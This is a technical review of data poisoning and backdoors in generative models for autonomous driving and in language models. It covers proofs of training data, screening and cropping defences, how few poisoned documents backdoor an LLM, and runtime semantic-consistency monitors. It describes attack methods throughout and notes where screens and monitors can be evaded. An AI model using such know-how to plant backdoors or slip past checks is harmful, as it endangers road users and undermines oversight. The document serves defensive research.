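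Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and an attacker who can predict when the snapshot program will reach an article can make a malicious edit just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. Hashing the snapshot would not help, because it would already contain the malicious edit. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia take the articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back until trusted moderators have had time to correct it.

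Changing web addresses might be a problem for a company that trains a world model on a list of web videos or builds on someone else's general-purpose model, but not for a driving company that stores its own recordings.

### Proofs of training data

A training record is only as reliable as the person or machine that wrote it. Suppose a supplier delivers a world model and says it was trained on a particular dataset. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) asked how an auditor could check such a claim without repeating the whole training run. In their method, the supplier gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training.

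The supplier has to derive the random seed $s$ for the training from the data itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, $\circ$ means joining, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short random number that the supplier chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example would completely change the order, so after training, the supplier would find it very hard to invent another dataset that would have led to the same model.

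The auditor next looks for traces of the declared examples in the checkpoints. A network is briefly better at examples it has just seen, and Choi and colleagues measure this by comparing its loss $L$ on an example $d$ with its average loss on a set $D_v$ that it never trained on:

$$M(d, W) = \operatorname{avg}_{d' \in D_v} L(d', W) - L(d, W)$$

$W$ stands for the weights at a checkpoint. Suppose the average loss on unseen examples is 3.2, and the loss on $d$ falls from 3.2 to 3.0 over the stretch of training that supposedly included it. $M$ then rises from 0 to 0.2. If the examples supposedly used in a stretch show no such rise on average, the supplier probably did not train on them then. When something looks wrong, the auditor can repeat that stretch from the previous checkpoint and check whether it produces nearly the same weights. Small random differences between computers make an exact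 match impossible.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2, a small language model, with a checkpoint after every 1,000 of its 18,000 training steps. The checks on order and memory used 1% of the examples and 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Rerunning any stretches of the training takes additional computing, and the auditor sees all of the supplier's data and code.

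The method is much better at confirming declared data than at finding undeclared data, since the auditor cannot test the network's memory of examples that the supplier has kept secret. Repeating the stretch of training that used those examples would expose them, and in experiments this revealed an addition of only 5% from a different source. But the auditor has to choose which stretch to repeat, and a modest addition leaves no visible jump in the weights to guide that choice. If the secret examples were all in one of 18 stretches, repeating two at random would find them only 11% of the time. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that they tested attacks only one at a time.

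*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses this weakness by recording every step. For each update, the system signs a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the network's state before and after. The fingerprint at the end of one step must match the one at the start of the next, so the supplier can't insert an unrecorded step between them. The system also checks a random sample of steps by repeating them. If it repeats each step with probability $p$, independently of the others, a supplier who cheats in $k$ steps escapes detection with probability $(1-p)^k$. With $p = 1\%$, this probability is 99% for a single false step and about 5% for 300.

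For a language model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. Liu and Sharma also let an auditor check whether a particular example was used in training, which would help a company that discovers a poisoned clip find out which of its models were trained on it. The fast version of the system depends entirely on a small, deliberately obscured program that signs the record on the supplier's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the supplier cannot forge or modify this program, an engineering judgement that could turn out to be wrong.

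Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that assumption. They let a supplier prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is difficult to prove because it is long, often random and far more complex than a single use of the finished model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only the changes to a small add-on to a language model. Even so, each training step took 16.8 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps proved one after another would take about 47 hours. Verifying a step took less than a hundredth of a second.

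Some newer systems certify the result of training instead of each step, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes as a separate class of proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, proves that a model with particular weights reaches a stated score on public test inputs. Such a proof offers little protection against a backdoor, because a poisoned model can also score well.

All these methods guard against a dishonest supplier, but none of them shows that the declared data is clean. In the world-model case, Shuai and colleagues used 64 clips in each training step, so with 5% of the clips poisoned, about 96% of the steps would have included at least one poisoned clip. If a supplier had hidden those clips from the record, repeating almost any step would have exposed the fraud. But in their scenario the developer is honest and unaware of the poisoned clips, which are part of the declared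 dataset, so every repeated step would match and the proof would be correct. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly assumes authenticated data and leaves forged datasets outside its threat model.

### Is authenticated data safe?

The case for relying on provenance can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Every training example carries a valid signature from a source that the developer has approved.
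2. Nobody has changed an example since its source signed it.
3. Approved sources do not sign data that they or others have tampered with.
4. A recording that nobody has tampered with teaches the model only what the developer intends.

If all four premises hold, the training data contains no poison. The developer can use cryptography to check the premises about signatures and later changes, as long as the keys stay secret. If an intruder alters signed files in a company's storage, those files will fail the check. The other two premises are about people and streets, and three kinds of attack exploit them.

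An employee with signing rights can poison a clip and then sign it. The signature is valid and nobody changes the clip afterwards, so the only assumption that fails is that sources are honest. Provenance still makes the insider's task harder. If the camera has already signed the original, the employee cannot reproduce that signature on an edited version and has to log the edit as a legitimate operation, which an auditor could repeat. The log also shows who signed the entry, which may deter some insiders and would help an investigation. But synthetic scenes and labels have no camera signature, so the company could require a second person to sign them, which would force an attacker to find an accomplice.

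A poisoned model from a hosting site can have a valid signature because the attacker is the publisher. The signature proves only that the download is the model the attacker published. Developers can refuse models from unknown publishers, but attackers can build up a reputation or take over a trusted account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises companies to seek formal certification that a supplier's data and models contain no known compromised data. This certification offers limited protection because a supplier may be unaware of compromised data or may lie about it.

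Authenticating the source of training data does not protect against staged scenes, even when everyone in the company is honest. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) used a driving simulator to train a network to recognise traffic-light colours. It was 99.6% accurate in the first town but only 65.5% accurate in a second, so it needed further training there. During that training, the attacker used electronic billboards beside the second town's lights to show a dog when the light was green, a cat when it was red and a fish when it was yellow. The camera images were authentic and the labels were correct, but the network learned to use the animals to identify the colours. The attacker then switched the animals around.

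With ordinary retraining, accuracy in the second town was 98.3%, even with billboards in the test images. After the attack, it fell to 77% when 3 of the 37 lights had billboards during training, 62% when 18 did, and 34% when all 37 did, which is about the same as guessing among three colours. Accuracy also fell at lights that had no billboard during training, to 85% after 3 billboards and 63% after 18.

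Patel and colleagues worked with a classifier in a simulated town, and an attacker on real streets would have to keep the billboards synchronised with the lights for as long as the company collected data. The objection to the argument does not depend on those details. The recordings taught the network something its developers did not intend, even though every signature would have been valid, every source honest and every file unchanged. A world model trained on such recordings could learn the same false connection.

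The argument therefore does not prove safety, but provenance still restricts attackers. If cameras sign their recordings and the developer checks every later step, an attacker can't simply edit files. They have to recruit someone with signing rights, become a supplier, or stage something in the street.

### What provenance would do in the three cases

Ding and colleagues poisoned a rain-removal network by pasting a red light into one image of a training pair and a green light into the same place in the other. If the company training the network had signed its pairs beforehand, checking the signatures would reveal an intruder's changes. The researchers could also place the lights where people rarely look, but the check would still detect them because a hash covers every pixel. Provenance would not stop an insider who altered the pairs before the company signed them.

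The company would need proof of how the publisher trained the rain-removal model it downloaded. Choi and colleagues' method would not provide this, because they exclude models trained alongside a second network, as this one was. Step-by-step training records might provide it, but Liu and Sharma tested theirs only on language models.

Provenance offers the least protection in the sign-generator case, because Aiken and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes the model. A developer who checked only for a valid signature would install the poisoned model.

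A full training record would be harder for the attacker to supply. The attack needs marked and sometimes wrongly labelled pictures, and a modified training procedure that adds the noise trigger during certain steps. If the attacker declared clean data and ordinary code, repeating the poisoned steps with these would not give the same weights. If the attacker declared everything truthfully, the developer could find the marks and the unusual code. A company could therefore insist on a verifiable training record for any generator it downloads, but this would rule out most of the public models it might want.

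Signed capture would be most useful in the world-model case. In each poisoned clip, Shuai and colleagues added the rider to the four earlier frames and left the four later frames unchanged. If the original camera had signed the sequence, the four edited frames would fail the check. A signature from the clips' supplier would not be enough, because the supplier could have edited the clips itself or received them already edited.

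An attacker cannot stage a scene in which a real rider vanishes from an open road between frames, but they might play an edited video of one on a screen in front of a camera that signs its recordings. The signature would be valid, so the developer would have to detect the screen from the images or from other sensors such as lidar.

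## Screening and cropping the training data

A poisoned record can carry a valid signature, so a developer also has to examine the data itself. Screening means searching for bad records and removing them before training, which depends on recognising the poison. Reshaping means changing every record, for example by cutting it into small pieces, so that undetected bad records have less effect on the model. This works without recognising the poison, but it also alters the clean data.

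Ding and colleagues tried one screening method on their poisoned data and proposed a reshaping method. The sign-generator and world-model studies tested neither method.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) introduced a screening method for classifiers. The developer trains the network on the untrusted data, runs every training example through it again, and records the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the network computes just before it assigns a label. A poisoned classifier gives two kinds of example the same label for different reasons. It recognises a real speed limit sign by its shape and digits, but it may label a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of a sticker. The activations within the speed limit class should therefore form two groups.

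To find the groups, a program shortens each list to a few numbers that keep most of the variation. It then applies k-means, which chooses two centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and assigns each example to the nearer one, so that the total squared distance is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\mu_1,\mu_2} \sum_i \min_{k \in \{1,2\}} \|a_i - \mu_k\|^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the shortened list for example $i$. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the method always produces two groups, even from clean data. The developer therefore needs a further test, such as whether one group is unusually small. The same survey notes that the groups overlap when the trigger is subtle. A single altered pixel defeated the method on a standard collection of small photographs.

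When Ding and colleagues applied activation clustering to their data, each of the two clusters held about half of the poisoned examples. Suppose a dataset has 800 pairs, of which 50 are poisoned, and k-means splits it into two groups of 400 with 25 poisoned pairs in each. Deleting either group discards half the data but leaves the poisoned share at 6.25%. Ding and colleagues also plotted the activations with two other methods and could hardly distinguish poisoned data from normal data.

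The method needed 40 gigabytes of memory for 800 pairs, or 50 megabytes per pair. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 classifier produces 2,048 numbers per image, or about 8 kilobytes. At 50 megabytes each, the 28,130 training records of the world-model case would need 1.4 terabytes. But memory is the smaller problem, since a developer could process the data in parts or rent a larger machine.

The larger problem is that no layer of a generative model clearly separates poisoned images from clean ones. A backdoor in a classifier has to change the network's single decision about an image, so it strongly alters the small set of features that determine that decision. A rain-removal network has to redraw the entire street, so its last layers hold detail about every part of the scene.

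K-means would be more likely to separate dark street scenes from bright ones than poisoned scenes from clean ones, because a pasted traffic light changes so little of the data. As a rough example, 50 megabytes can hold 12.5 million four-byte numbers. If two unrelated clean scenes differ by one unit in each number, the squared distance between them is 12.5 million. A pasted traffic light that changes 0.1% of the numbers by one unit adds 12,500, a thousandth as much.

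Training pairs also have no labels, so the program has to compare every street with every other street when it screens data for a restoration model, whereas for a classifier it compares speed limit signs only with other speed limit signs. The difficulty extends beyond rain removal. According to *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025), most backdoor detection methods are designed for classifiers and do not carry over directly to diffusion models. Clustering small patches instead of whole images might make a pasted light easier to spot, but there seems to be no published test of this on a poisoned driving model.

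### Comparing the two images of a pair

Clustering makes no use of the fact that both images in a restoration pair should show the same street. A pair check does. The developer runs an object detector on the rainy image and on the clean one and compares the results. For each object, the detector reports a type, a state such as red or green, and a box around it. Two boxes $A$ and $B$ probably belong to the same object if they largely coincide, which the intersection over union measures:

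$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

An IoU of 1 means the boxes are identical, and 0 means they do not overlap. The program could flag any two boxes that have an IoU above 0.5 but differ in type or state.

Nobody seems to have published a test of such a check on a poisoned driving dataset, so the case for it rests on reasoning. That case looks strong for the rain-removal attack, because Ding and colleagues pasted a red light into one image and a green light into the same place in the other. The detected boxes would coincide, but the light states would contradict each other. The check should flag such contradictions and ignore objects that are merely missing from the rainy image, because raindrops often hide objects from a detector but do not usually turn a red light green.

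An attacker can make altered images harder to detect by putting fewer false lights in each. In the always-on version, each altered image contained five. If the detector detected each contradiction 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would miss all five in about 1% of the images. Ding and colleagues also tried a concealed version with a single light in each altered image, placed where people rarely look. The same detector would miss 40% of these. A program does not overlook the edge of an image as a tired reviewer might, but a detector trained on ordinary streets may fail to recognise a light pasted onto a tree or cut off by the border.

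In the version with the cartoon trigger, half of the altered pairs showed a red light that stayed red, to teach the network to behave normally without the cartoon. These pairs would pass the check, but they do no harm once the developer has deleted the contradictory pairs, because they teach only correct behaviour.

An even simpler check for artificial rain needs no detector. If the rainy image $O$ is the clean image $B$ plus grey streaks $S$, so that $O = B + S$, then the difference $O - B$ should never be negative and should be about the same in the red, green and blue channels. If the rainy image shows a red light where the clean one shows a green light, the difference might be +200 in red and −200 in green, which adding grey streaks cannot produce. The check would not work on photographs taken through wet glass, because real drops bend and darken the light.

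The world-model case is much harder to screen. The rider that Shuai and colleagues inserted appears in the earlier frames but not the later ones, and a real cyclist also disappears when turning into a side street or passing behind a van.

If a road user left the view in one of every ten ordinary clips, a check of 28,130 records would flag about 2,800 clean ones. The more heavily poisoned dataset had 2,613 poisoned training windows, so even if the check found them all, about half of the clips it flagged would be clean. A team could review those 5,400 flagged clips by hand, but the same rate would produce 250,000 false alarms in comma.ai's 2.5 million one-minute records.

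The developer could reduce the false alarms by checking whether the disappearance was possible. An oncoming rider normally grows larger and drifts towards the side of the picture before leaving it. A tracking program can estimate where the rider should be in the next frame and flag the clip if the rider is missing even though that place is well inside the picture and nothing blocks the view of it. Shuai and colleagues adjusted the rider's size and position to imitate natural oncoming movement, which would make the next position easier to predict.

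The developer could also compare the camera with other sensors. The nuScenes recordings include lidar, and a rider edited only into the camera image would be missing from the lidar data. This comparison would expose the edit in the earlier frames, without any judgement about the future. It would not help with video from the internet, which has no lidar, or against an attacker who also altered the lidar data. Shuai and colleagues tested no screening and name detection methods as a task for future research.

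In the sign-generator case, the developer never sees the poisoned training data and can screen only the images the model generates. Generated signs do not come in pairs, so the developer has no second image to compare them with. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes the same kind of attack on a classifier that may also train on real data.

### Poison that looks normal

Some poison shows up only when a reviewer looks at many pictures together. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) puts a logo into many of a picture generator's training images, and the generator then adds the logo to its own pictures without any trigger. Filters that check one picture at a time have difficulty detecting this. A common filter measures how well a picture matches its caption, which a small logo on a cup barely affects.

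GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, detected the repeated pattern when it was given several pictures at once and asked about the whole set. Once it had found the logo in one picture, it consistently found it in later ones. This took a lot of computation, and *Silent Branding Attack* leaves a more efficient method to future work.

A developer could screen generated traffic signs in the same way, by showing a model fifty pictures of one class and asking it which details recur. This would probably find the magenta square that Aiken and colleagues used, but a subtler mark would be harder to find.

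*BadSR*, the attack on super-resolution networks, uses poison that would be difficult to find by comparing the two images in each pair. An earlier attack on image-to-image networks replaced the large image of each poisoned pair with a visibly different one, which had a PSNR of only 5.3 decibels and an SSIM of 0.10 relative to the original. *BadSR* instead changes the large image slightly, so that it resembles the attacker's chosen picture to another neural network while a person still sees the original. The changed image has a PSNR of 29.0 decibels and an SSIM of 0.69. The trigger in the small image is also nearly invisible. An object detector would probably find the same objects in both images, so the pair would pass the check.

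In *BadSR*, with 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 81% to 90% of triggered images across five networks and three test sets. Halving the poisoned share reduced the success rate from 86% to 68% on one network. *BadSR* also tested two simple ways of altering the small images before training. Storing the colours less precisely left the success rate at 70% or more on every network. JPEG compression gradually weakened the attack as image quality fell, but the drop was large on only one network, and heavy compression defeats the purpose of a network meant to restore detail.

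An attacker can also poison a dataset without altering any images. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) replace some images with other genuine ones to change how often two features appear together, without changing how often each appears.

Imagine 1,000 street images, half of them taken at night and half of them showing a cyclist, with 250 images of each combination. The attacker replaces 100 night images that show a cyclist with night images that do not, and 100 empty daytime images with daytime images that show a cyclist. The dataset still has 500 night images and 500 cyclists, but only 150 cyclists at night. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures the change:

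$$\text{MCC} = \frac{P_{11}P_{00} - P_{10}P_{01}}{\sqrt{P_{1\cdot}P_{0\cdot}P_{\cdot 1}P_{\cdot 0}}}$$

$P_{11}$ is the share of images with both features, $P_{00}$ the share with neither, and $P_{10}$ and $P_{01}$ the shares with only one. The terms under the root are the overall shares with and without each feature. Before the attack, the MCC is 0. Afterwards it is $(0.15 \times 0.15 - 0.35 \times 0.35)/0.25 = -0.4$. A generator trained on these images would produce too few cyclists at night, and a detector trained on the generator's images would have too few examples of them to learn from.

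Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on portraits and food pictures, with ten clean and ten poisoned models for each setting. For one pair of features, an open mouth and lipstick, the MCC in the generated portraits rose from 0.13 to 0.48 with one generator and from 0.02 to 0.20 with a diffusion model. The frequency of each feature did not change significantly. FID was significantly worse for the poisoned versions of the first generator, but not for those of the diffusion model. However, a developer would have no clean model for comparison.

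This attack needs far more poisoned data than the others. In the most extreme experiment, Mohus and colleagues replaced 58% of the images. When they varied the attacker's share of the dataset, the effect became statistically significant only above about 10%. A company that supplies a large part of the training data could poison that much of it, but an outsider who uploads a few clips could not.

Mohus and colleagues argue that screening for unusual records should fail because no single record is unusual. They propose measuring the association between every pair of labelled features, flagging the most extreme ones, and then resampling or relabelling the data until the flagged features are independent. They have not tested this. With 100 labelled features, there are 4,950 pairs to examine, and many strong associations are genuine. For example, umbrellas appear mostly in the rain, and a developer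 who removed that association would distort the dataset.

A driving company could more safely compare a supplier's data with its own recordings from the same area, and Mohus and colleagues suggest using a small trusted dataset as a reference. The same calculation might expose the sign generator. In the same-class variant on the North American signs, the mark appeared in 11.7% of the pictures in the attacked class and in none from other classes. With 40 classes of equal size, the MCC between mark and class would be about 0.34. But the calculation requires a label for the mark, so someone has to notice the mark first.

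### Random cropping

Ding and colleagues propose training on small pieces cut at random from each pair instead of on whole images. This suits rain removal because the network can learn what a raindrop looks like and how to fill in the space behind it without understanding the whole street. They expected cropping to force an attacker to poison more images. Favouring crops from the centre would also make it harder to hide poison near the border. The attacker would have to place the trigger close to the object it affects, where people are more likely to notice it.

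An example along one dimension shows how this works. Take an image 1,000 pixels wide, a crop 250 pixels wide and a trigger 200 pixels to the right of a traffic light, with both well away from the edges. The crop can start anywhere from 0 to 750. It contains the light if it starts within the 250 pixels to the left of it, and it contains both the light and the trigger only if it starts within 50 pixels of the light. For an image of width $W$, a crop of width $c$ and a distance $d$ smaller than $c$:

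$$P(\text{light}) = \frac{c}{W-c} = \frac{250}{750} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad P(\text{both}) = \frac{c-d}{W-c} = \frac{50}{750} = \frac{1}{15}$$

Only one in five crops that contain the light also contains the trigger. The other four show a red light turning green without the trigger. If the network learns from these, it will turn lights green even when the trigger is absent, and an ordinary test with red lights can reveal the fault. If it doesn't, it has only a fifth as many examples to learn the backdoor from.

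The backdoor may survive cropping. Half of the attacker's altered images have no trigger and show the light staying red. On average, 15 crops from one of these images include five in which the light stays red, while 15 crops from an image with the trigger include four in which the light appears without the trigger and turns green. A network trained to minimize the average absolute difference does best by following the majority, so it would tend to leave lights without the trigger red. Real red lights in the clean images would strengthen that tendency. Cropping makes examples that contain both the light and the trigger rarer, but all of them still show the light turning green.

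Training also goes through the same images many times, with new crops each time. After 20 passes, the chance that an image with the trigger has produced at least one crop containing both objects is $1 - (14/15)^{20}$, or about 75%.

An attacker who knows the size of the crops can move the trigger closer to the light. At a distance of 50 pixels, four out of five crops that contain the light also contain the trigger. Smaller crops would counter this, but they have to be large enough to show a raindrop and its surroundings. Ding and colleagues' experiment with the cartoon trigger shows that distance matters in practice, because they chose a training set of smaller images to make training more likely to sample the cartoon and the light together.

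They admit that cropping does not completely block the attack. In a preliminary study, they could still plant hidden behaviour in some models without poisoning much more of the data. They give no figures, so it is impossible to say how much protection cropping provided. *BadSR* trained its networks on patches of 128 by 128 pixels, but did not compare crop sizes or test cropping as a defence. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the image rather than an object in one place, so a crop would probably still contain part of it.

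Cropping does little against the other attacks. A network that always turns red lights green has no separate trigger, so every crop that includes the light teaches the false behaviour. The same applies to the world model, where the yellow rider is both the trigger and the object that disappears. In the sign generator's pictures, the mark is inside the sign, so cropping it out would often remove part of the sign too.

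Ding and colleagues also suggest flipping images and swapping their colour channels. Flipping would still teach the network to turn red lights green, because mirroring an image does not change its colours. Swapping the red and green channels in both images would produce pairs in which a green light turns red. The network might then learn to exchange the two colours, which is no safer, although a test could reveal this fault more easily.

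### Rebuilding and enlarging the dataset

If the rain is artificial, a better option than cropping is for the developer to discard the supplier's rainy images and add new rain to the clean ones. The attack depends on a contradiction between the two images in a pair, and making the rainy image from the clean one removes that contradiction. If the attacker has put a green light into a clean image, the new rainy version will also show a green light, so the pair trains the network to leave the light unchanged.

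The same idea should work against *BadSR*. Its trigger is in the small image, so a developer who shrinks the large images again gets small ones without the trigger. This is inferred from how the attacks work, not from a test. The method cannot help with pairs photographed through wet and dry glass, because the developer cannot recreate the wet image from the dry one. It also cannot help with a world model, because nobody can calculate the past from the future.

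Developers often enlarge a dataset with synthetic examples, which might also dilute any poison in it. In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues cite earlier studies, mostly of flat images, in which augmentation reduced the effect of poisoning. They tested augmentation on point clouds, the sets of points in space that a lidar produces. They damaged some of the training objects by deleting half of their points at random, without changing the labels. In one scenario, they trained a classifier directly on this data. In the other, they trained a generative model on it and then trained the classifier on the model's output.

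| Training objects poisoned | Attack success, original data | Attack success, generated data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

The generative model made the poisoning more effective at every level. Lazrag and colleagues understate the effect because they divide the additional misses in the attacked class by all test objects, half of which belong to another class. At 40% poisoning, the classifier trained on generated objects missed an additional 35% or so of the attacked class after the attack, compared with about 12% for the one trained on the original data.

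The experiment used computer-designed shapes rather than scans of real streets, and the attack had no trigger. A generative model trained on damaged objects may also produce worse objects overall. The results therefore show that generating more data does not reliably clean a poisoned dataset, but they are not evidence against cropping, which adds no synthetic objects.

### How few poisoned examples are enough?

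No screening method finds everything, so a developer needs to know how much poisoned data a model can tolerate. For language models, a larger dataset does not appear to be safer, although researchers usually state this amount as a percentage, which suggests that it is. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

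The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on every size of model, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

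If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, an imperfect screen can be very useful. A screen that finds 90% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 25, well below the 100 that failed to poison the model in the experiment. The attacker could respond by submitting 2,500, but that would give the developer many more chances to discover the attack.

Nobody knows whether a similar number applies to image or video models. To find out, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned examples constant and vary the amount of clean data. None of the studies of poisoned driving models did this. Shuai and colleagues compared 1,268 poisoned training windows with 2,613 in a dataset of the same size, so the number and percentage of poisoned windows rose together.

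Poisoning a driving model might take more examples than poisoning a language model, or fewer. It might take more because the phrase that triggered the language models was always the same string of characters, whereas a yellow rider looks different in every clip and the model has to recognise the rider at various distances and in different light. Producing gibberish is also probably easier to learn than drawing a convincing empty road, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. It might take fewer because language models usually train on most of their text about once, while Shuai and colleagues' full training run passed over the clips 20 times, so each poisoned clip could influence the model repeatedly.

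The answer would matter greatly to a company with a large fleet. If 250 one-minute clips were enough to poison a model, they would make up 0.01% of comma.ai's training video, and a reviewer who watched 1,000 randomly chosen clips would have less than a 10% chance of seeing any of them.

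## Monitoring outputs for unexpected changes of meaning

Some poisoned examples will survive any screening, and a downloaded model may arrive with its backdoor already in place. The developer can still watch what the model produces. A semantic consistency check tests whether the objects in a scene and their states are the same before and after the generative model. Let $s(x)$ be the list of objects that a detector finds in image $x$, each with its type, position and state. For a camera frame $I$ and a restoration model $G$, the check requires

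$$s(G(I)) \approx s(I)$$

The approximation sign allows boxes to shift by a few pixels and the detector to find objects that the rain had hidden, but it does not allow a red light to turn green. The developer does not need to know the trigger, because the check tests for the damage the trigger causes.

Output monitoring runs the pair check from data screening in the car. This is harder than screening training pairs, where a developer can take days and delete every doubtful pair. The monitor has only a fraction of a second and no true clean image for comparison.

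### Why image quality is the wrong thing to monitor

PSNR barely changes when a lamp is recoloured. In a restored frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels with a PSNR of 30 decibels, an error of 200 in two of the three colour channels of a lamp 15 pixels square lowers the score by only about 0.4 decibels. Driving from one street into the next would probably change it by more. PSNR also cannot be calculated on the road, because there is no clean reference image. Some quality scores work without a reference, but they measure faults such as blur and noise, and a lamp can be the wrong colour without being blurred or noisy.

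A model can improve the quality of a picture and still change its meaning, even when nobody has tampered with the model. Pham (2026), in *TaskGuard*, shows a rainy picture in which a detector correctly finds a cow. After an unpoisoned network removes the rain, the picture looks better, but the detector reports a horse with greater confidence. In another example, the network removes real rain and the detector then finds a car where there is none. *From Filters to VLMs* (2025), a comparison of methods for removing fog, likewise warns that models tuned for attractive pictures can make objects harder to detect correctly. Its remedy is a text prompt that tells the model to preserve the layout and the objects. Such a prompt may help an unpoisoned model, but it cannot replace checking the output.

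### The monitor step by step

Take a rainy frame with a red light that a poisoned network turns green. The monitor keeps a copy of the raw frame and proceeds as follows:

1. It runs an object detector on the raw frame and on the restored one. The detector reports a red light in the first and a green light in the second.
2. It matches the boxes by their overlap, as in the pair check.
3. It compares the type and state of each matched pair and lists the objects that appear in only one frame.
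4. It looks for confirmation elsewhere. A map can confirm that a traffic light hangs at this junction, and lidar can confirm that a rider is on the road. Neither can tell red from green, but a second camera whose images bypass the network can.
5. If the contradiction remains, it raises an alarm, and the car's fallback design determines what happens next.

Objects that appear in only one frame need separate rules, because revealing hidden objects is what the network is for.

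| Raw frame | Restored frame | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | Green light | Alarm |
| Rider | No rider | Alarm |
| Nothing detected | Rider | Accept for now and seek confirmation |
| Nothing detected | Green light | Do not treat as permission to drive |

The last two rows differ because the mistakes have different consequences. Braking for a rider who is not there can be dangerous in traffic but usually is not, whereas a car that acts on a false green light may enter a junction against a red one.

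### How often would it be wrong?

At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. A monitor that wrongly reports a contradiction in only 0.1% of them raises 36 false alarms an hour. Real attacks would be much rarer. If the trigger appeared once in 1,000 hours of driving, there would be 36,000 false alarms for every true one.

Waiting until the contradiction has lasted for three frames reduces false alarms, but by much less than it would if errors in successive frames were independent. With independent errors, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion, and a car would drive for about 28,000 hours between false alarms. But a wet reflection that causes an error in one frame is usually still there in the next. If each error has a 50% chance of continuing, the 36 wrong frames form about 18 episodes an hour. A quarter of these last for three frames or more, so the driver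 still gets four or five false alarms an hour. Waiting for the third frame also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres.

The monitor would be more useful if it checked only traffic lights, signs and road users near the planned path. A parked car that turns into a van in the output does not matter much.

The 0.1% is an assumption, and Pham's measurements suggest that it could be optimistic. When clean networks restored 2,400 artificially degraded pictures of everyday scenes, the detector became less accurate or missed additional objects 18.1% of the time. The same happened in six of 198 photographs (3%) of roads in real rain. At ten frames a second, 3% is about 1,100 frames an hour. Few of these errors would involve the colour of a traffic light, and many would belong to the same episode, so a well-designed monitor should raise far fewer alarms.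 Some of those alarms would also be useful, because a rider erased from the image is in as much danger whether the network is clean or poisoned.

### The nearest published tests

Nobody appears to have tested a semantic consistency check on a poisoned restoration model or a poisoned driving world model. The closest test on restoration is that of *TaskGuard*, a program that decides whether to give the detector the restored or the raw version of each image.

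Ideally, it would choose by comparing the detector's loss $L$ on the raw image $I_d$ and on the restored image $I_c$, given the true objects $Y$:

$$B = L(I_d; Y) - L(I_c; Y)$$

If $B$ is positive, restoration helped. A car does not have $Y$, so *TaskGuard* uses the detector's findings in the restored image as provisional labels. It calculates how the loss would respond to small changes in each part of the raw image and compares this with the changes the network made. A simple regression then estimates $B$ from the result and some statistics about both images.

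Pham trained this regression only on noisy pictures and then tested it on artificial rain. Restoring every image increased the detector's loss in 32.5% of cases. Using *TaskGuard* to filter the restored images reduced this share to 7.7%, but also lowered average precision, a standard detector accuracy score from 0 to 1, from 0.546 to 0.535. On the photographs of real rain, *TaskGuard* accepted only 8 of the 198 restored images. Average precision was 0.377, compared with 0.382 for restoring everything and 0.358 for restoring nothing. A car that went back to the raw image after an alarm would therefore have lost little accuracy on these roads, at least with this detector.

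Pham tested only clean networks. If a poisoned network turns a red light green, the provisional label comes from the green light. The network's change then makes the raw image agree better with that label, so *TaskGuard* would tend to count the change as an improvement. The detector in these experiments also used a standard list of object types that includes traffic lights but not their colours. A monitor against poisoning has to take its labels from the raw image or from another sensor, and those labels have to include states such as a light's colour.

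Some driving models write out their reasoning before they choose a path. In the nearest test in driving, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether the path matches that reasoning. People judged the reasoning reliable in 100 of 150 pairs of reasoning and path from one such model. On those 100, the best monitor had an F1 score of 0.82, while a simpler monitor based on fixed rules scored 0.38. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that the monitor finds, and a perfect score is 1.

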